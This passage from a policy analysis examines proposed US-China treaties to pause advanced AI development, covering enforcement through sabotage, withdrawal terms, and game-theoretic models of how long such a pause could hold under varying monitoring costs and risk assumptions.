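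A government could use its key in an unrelated dispute, for instance by shutting down its rival's AI during a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if only two powers are in charge and both must approve, the offender can veto enforcement. The draft already has this problem, because it allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely, and the Council can't act without the offender's consent. Both sides would also have little reason to trust the locks yet.

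As a last resort, the draft lets any member launch cyberattacks on a dangerous AI project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. That member must first try milder measures if there is time, explain publicly what it is doing, and stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claimed that the threat of sabotage already deters the major powers without a treaty. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded.

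That claim is hard to test. Companies in both countries have kept building more capable models since 2025, so the threat hasn't stopped the race, though Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nobody has made an open bid for dominance yet. Deterrence also requires each side to know which actions would provoke an attack and to expect its rival to notice them in time. The draft could help with both by setting a numerical limit and gathering chips at known addresses. But a military could be reluctant to disclose those addresses, because its rival could use them as a list of targets.

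The precedents for using force aren't very reassuring. Scher and colleagues cite the cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, a much stronger country attacked one without nuclear weapons, and Iraq had already suspended its weapons programs before the bombing. An American attack on a Chinese data center, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, and a promise not to retaliate, signed years earlier, might do little to prevent it.

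The legal argument is also weak. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defense, which applies "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model isn't obviously an armed attack. The draft would even permit attacks on countries that never signed the treaty.

### Leaving the treaty and lifting the limits

A member could leave the draft treaty under the usual "extraordinary events" clause, with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them. After leaving, it could still face an attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

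Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for these exit conditions. They make sense if superintelligence would kill everyone, because the danger doesn't depend on whether its maker belongs to a treaty. But they leave very little of the right to withdraw. The United States would be agreeing to give up most of its AI industry if it ever left, and the Senate would probably object. A superpower that was determined to leave would be more likely to keep its chips and risk the other members' response.

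The draft gives no end date. Its members would meet every three years to review it, and the notes suggest lifting the limits once researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and agreed that their methods worked. Finke thinks the question of how an agreement should end has received too little attention. He surveyed the exit terms of eight treaties, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none defined success in a way that would end the treaty. Members have used the exit terms of four of the eight: Japan left the naval treaty, North Korea left the nuclear one, and the United States left both the missile defense treaty and the Paris Agreement.

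Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. The parties would then have to agree on those conditions. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a third of what Scher and colleagues require.

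The two plans differ most if the United States and China disagree about whether AI has become safe. Under the draft, either country can keep the limits in place by refusing to change them, whereas under Finke's plan a country that wants to resume can let the five years run out. A country that is behind might therefore withhold approval under the draft to stop the leader from moving ahead, while Finke's plan gives more power to whichever country is impatient to resume. As Finke points out, a known end date also lets companies prepare to race again the day the limits end.

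Good conditions for relaxing the limits are hard to write. An absence of AI accidents would be fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause accidents on purpose. Progress in safety would be a more accurate guide, but governments could argue about how to measure it. One possible test is whether well-paid testers can get a model to produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours without getting a model to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

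Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could build advanced AI, partly because he thinks the 1922 naval treaty was relatively successful. That is a strange example, since Japan used that treaty's exit terms.

### Whether either power would sign

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. Neither has since endorsed limits like these. The United States would have to give up its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months. China would have to stop just when it thinks it can catch up. Both would lose some of the benefits of better AI and take on the cost of monitoring.

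Another objection is that a government that gathers the country's AI chips in a few places and tracks its scientists could misuse that power at home. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a dozen people at one company, would have far more power than any inspector. That is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to anyone else the draft looks like a large and certain increase in state power to prevent something that may never happen.

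Scher and colleagues' main argument for signing is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade governments. That risk may make them want a treaty, but it wouldn't necessarily make them keep it. In Gan's table, a country that put the chance of catastrophe from advancing alone at 20 percent still did better by cheating than by pausing, and at 10 percent the temptation would be larger. A government that believed the risk was 10 percent might therefore sign sincerely and still cheat if it thought it could get away with it. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues put so much effort into inspections and punishments.

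Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the treaty. The United States and China would start with joint statements, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before large training runs. The promises about nuclear weapons and the planned incident channel already cover a little of this. They would negotiate the training ban in the third stage, the first that could require either country to slow down.

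## How long a pause between two AI powers could hold

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted could halt AI for decades, and Finke's agreement would run for five years. Both depend on the United States and China continuing to prefer the agreement to advancing in secret. In November 2026, Gan published a model of how long two AI powers would keep that preference. In its main example, they can sustain a pause for about a year and a half.

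The model starts from the payoff table in which restraint by both countries is worth 2.5 to each, a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and a race is worth 1.0. It adds the time a country has to respond to cheating and the cost of watching for it.

### Plan A

Gan's model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario for how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* (2026), by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, presents Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction.

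In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Developers may train models only in audited clusters and must make their research transparent. The governments trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls joint regulation the scenario's "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

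The pause could also last longer than five years. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, it could continue indefinitely if researchers still hadn't worked out how to make AI share human goals.

### What monitoring must achieve and what it costs

With these payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile once the rival has a 32 percent chance of discovering it in time. Gan assumes that evidence of a secret program turns up at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If the rival has *w* months in which a response would still work, the chance of at least one finding in time is

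1 − e^(−*mw*).

For that chance to reach 32 percent, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383, so the countries need at least 0.383 ÷ *w* findings a month. With a window of 12 months, they need about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

Monitoring that produces *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056, findings a month. To deter cheating at that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27), or about 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than restraint raises it, and both countries would rather race.

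### Why the window shrinks

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. It improves through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, the leader's ideas account for 81 percent of its progress. But if the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

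For a follower whose own research runs at a steady speed, the catch-up time is the leader's head start multiplied by

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*,

where *u* is the progress it gets from the leader's ideas divided by the progress it makes itself. If *u* is 3.9, the catch-up time is about twice the head start. If the follower learns almost nothing from the leader, the two are about equal. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time both come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, since nobody has measured them.

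While both countries honor the pause, the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Extra chips bring diminishing returns, so research speed at a given level of AI doubles only every year. A country that starts cheating later in the pause therefore has the same distance to cover but more computing power.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost |
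|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement is barely worth keeping at month 18 and not worth keeping at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is when support for the pause ends. Officials who looked only at the capability gap would miss this, because the follower would be exactly as far behind as on the first day.

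A fixed inspection standard would fail in the same way. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret program would be fast enough at the start of the pause, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

The window shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty that also limited the supply of new chips could keep it open longer. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, support would end at month 10.9. Better algorithms would presumably shorten the window too, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research.

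Plan A's open research helps each government see what the other is doing, but it also gives a secret program more to learn from. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so spreading them faster should shorten it. Plan A would also fail to trace 1.5 percent of existing chips, which might matter because the follower's own research in the model needs the equivalent of only about 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power.

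### What changes the date

| Change to the main example | Month when support ends |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A response takes one month to organize | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months to organize | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
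| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

How long a pause could hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough. Support would then last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. At twice the cost, the window would have to be almost 14 months, longer than it is even on the first day. This is a good argument for spending money on verification technology before anyone negotiates a pause.

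Each month a government takes to organize its response shortens the time an agreement could hold by about four months. Governments have often taken much longer than a month, as the United States did over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk.

Safety research helps by making the agreement more valuable. In the main example, the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. If it agreed to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors could check this, the simulated chance of a catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries become willing to pay more for monitoring. A window of 5.44 months becomes long enough, and the pause lasts until month 25.5. The gain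 disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

Rivals that are more evenly matched have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and doesn't rely on the leader's ideas, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries wouldn't pay for that much monitoring at the original price, but they could start an agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

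If the countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately. How long the pause can last then depends on how big a lead that country needs before the other can no longer respond. The pause can last until month 12.4 if the necessary lead is 12 months of progress, but it can't start if the necessary lead is six months.

This gives the United States a reason to protect its lead even if it wants an agreement. Tighter chip restrictions might cut the follower's own research speed by 25 percent, which would lengthen the catch-up time to 13.5 months. But a stronger leader would probably expect a larger share of control, which leaves the follower less to gain from cooperating. If the leader's share in a race rose from 50 percent to 60, support would end at month 2.9. The model doesn't link the two effects, so it can't show which would be larger.

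### How reliable the date is

Gan acknowledges that the values assigned to survival and control in the payoff table are not based on evidence. The risks in the table are also lower than those in the AI Futures Project's worked example, where unrestrained development has a 75 percent chance of causing catastrophe. The simulated chance is 80 percent when two countries race.

When a race is that dangerous, the leader would at first rather keep waiting after a breach than respond, so its threat to respond doesn't deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but the countries can then sustain the agreement only until month 10.4. If unrestrained development has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that support for the agreement ends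 at month 0.1. Plan A's five-year pause looks difficult in all of these cases.

At the 32 percent threshold, a secret advance succeeds 68 percent of the time. Even if the countries spent all their gains from cooperation on monitoring, a cheat would have about a 51 percent chance of success on the first day. Reducing that chance to 10 percent would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. A government that would feel safe only at 10 percent might therefore refuse the agreement.

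Even when the pause can hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The model's cost of monitoring includes only resources, not what inspectors might learn about a country's weaknesses, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Including that risk would shorten the pause or prevent it. False alarms might do the same, but the model assumes that every finding is true.

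Gan may be too pessimistic in treating being overtaken during the pause as decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader doesn't respond until the 36-month pause ends. The follower moves ahead, but it then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader restarts, passes it and reaches the most advanced level in the model first, at month 39.6. If a country has to finish first to win, this follower has little reason to cheat unless it can use its temporary lead, for example to sabotage the leader's program.

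Gan's example also starts the pause earlier than Plan A does, freezing the leader when AI can automate the programming work in AI research rather than when AI matches top human experts. The window shrinks with either starting point, but the dates might differ.

The safety gained from a pause is also uncertain. In the simulation, a 24-month pause by both countries reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. This assumes that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other country's program. If the other program continues to the end and remains dangerous, the same pause leaves the chance at 79 percent.

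### The case that it is a stag hunt

All of this assumes that a successful breakout is worth more than restraint by both sides. Katzke and Futerman reject that assumption because they expect a race to bring war, loss of control or a takeover at home. They start from two premises that advocates of racing already accept: that the first country with superintelligence could defeat every other military, including by disabling other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

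They argue that an advantage that decisive would have to appear suddenly, because rivals could copy or attack a project that gained ground slowly. But a sudden leap in AI's abilities is also when developers would have the most trouble keeping control. Secrecy wouldn't help much either, because rivals who could steal the project's work would keep up, and those who couldn't would have more reason to bomb it.

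Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and advancing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good if *p* is at least one-ninth, or about 11 percent, so a government could think its rival would probably cheat and still do best to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement could work with far from perfect inspections and little enforcement.

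Their conclusion follows from their premises, but the table mostly restates that conclusion, since they chose the 10 and the 2 to illustrate a stag hunt. A government that wants to dominate its rivals, or trusts its own engineers, would choose different numbers. Their confidence in inspections also assumes that a superintelligence project would need enormous new data centers that satellites could see. A country could instead cheat by misusing data centers it had already declared. They concede that control would be harder if developers could train such a system across scattered sites or with much less computing power.

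### What a moratorium is worth to a selfish state

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how much a government would have to fear losing control before a moratorium served its own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

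In the model, two countries each choose to pause or race. A racer is more likely to win, but its victory has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing without a catastrophe is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe has a payoff of −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

Suppose the countries are equally capable, and both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82 percent of the time, so racing is worth

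0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

That is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. A similar calculation shows when a country would pause even though its rival was racing.

| Cost of catastrophe, if victory is worth 1 | What equal rivals do |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| More than 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect of each other |

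The middle row is the stag hunt. When *C* is 3, for example, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause too. That threshold is much higher than the one in Katzke and Futerman's table, but lower than the roughly 74 percent in Gan's table when advancing alone carries a 38 percent risk of catastrophe.

The result can differ when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries paused. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, because racing is the follower's only good chance of winning. A pause by both is stable only when *C* is above 3.6. By these formulas, equality makes a pause easier, which is the opposite of Gan's main comparison. The models differ because Roussel and colleagues have each country choose only once, so a large lead can't give time to respond.

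Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite polls, researchers' warnings, the Bletchley summit and the new institutes for testing AI. This is fairly weak evidence of what the people who would decide think. A majority of Americans can worry about AI while their president says that whoever wins will win everything. Most of the government actions they cite also date from 2023 and 2024, before the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration.

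### The beliefs that separate the models

Gan values catastrophe at 0, survival without control at 1 and survival with full control at 5, so victory adds 4 and catastrophe subtracts 1. On the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, Gan's value for *C* would be only 0.25. At that value, their model also predicts a race between equals. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival will find 0.25 far too low.

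But raising the value of survival doesn't turn Gan's game into a stag hunt. Suppose survival is worth 5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. Restraint by both is then worth 6.1, a successful breakout 6.4, a race 3.4, and waiting while the rival advances 3.8. A breakout is still worth more than mutual restraint, and greater fear of catastrophe has made it safer, because the victim would now rather wait than race. Game theorists call this chicken, because each side hopes to advance while the other backs down. A breakout stops being attractive only if survival is worth more than 8.

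Raising the risk of a lone advance from 20 percent to 38 percent, close to the 40 percent risk of a race, did produce a stag hunt. The dispute is therefore largely about whether one country advancing alone is nearly as dangerous as two countries racing. Roussel and colleagues assume that it is. In their model, a lone racer causes a catastrophe about 12 percent of the time and a race 15 percent. There is some reason to agree, since a secret program would hurry to finish before anyone found it and couldn't ask outsiders to check its safety. But a country confident of its lead might take more care.

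How long a pause could hold also depends on the value of victory. In Gan's formula, neither country would want to advance at all if full control were worth less than 2 instead of 4. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that experts disagree about how valuable victory would be. Some fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines and missile launchers and destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent that, and others expect spies to make any lead temporary.

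The models also differ on what happens after a pause. In Katzke and Futerman's model, an agreement means that nobody builds superintelligence and both countries stay secure. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one country still wins after the pause, but more safely. Plan A is closer to the latter model, because development restarts in 2040. A government that expects the contest to resume has more reason to spend the pause preparing for it, and to suspect its rival of doing the same.

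That suspicion could be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If the rivalry is a stag hunt and they are right about China, American officials may already have enough reason to trust China and hold back. If it is a prisoners' dilemma, China's present restraint would give the United States more to gain from advancing in secret, and Chinese officials would have to consider that before signing anything.
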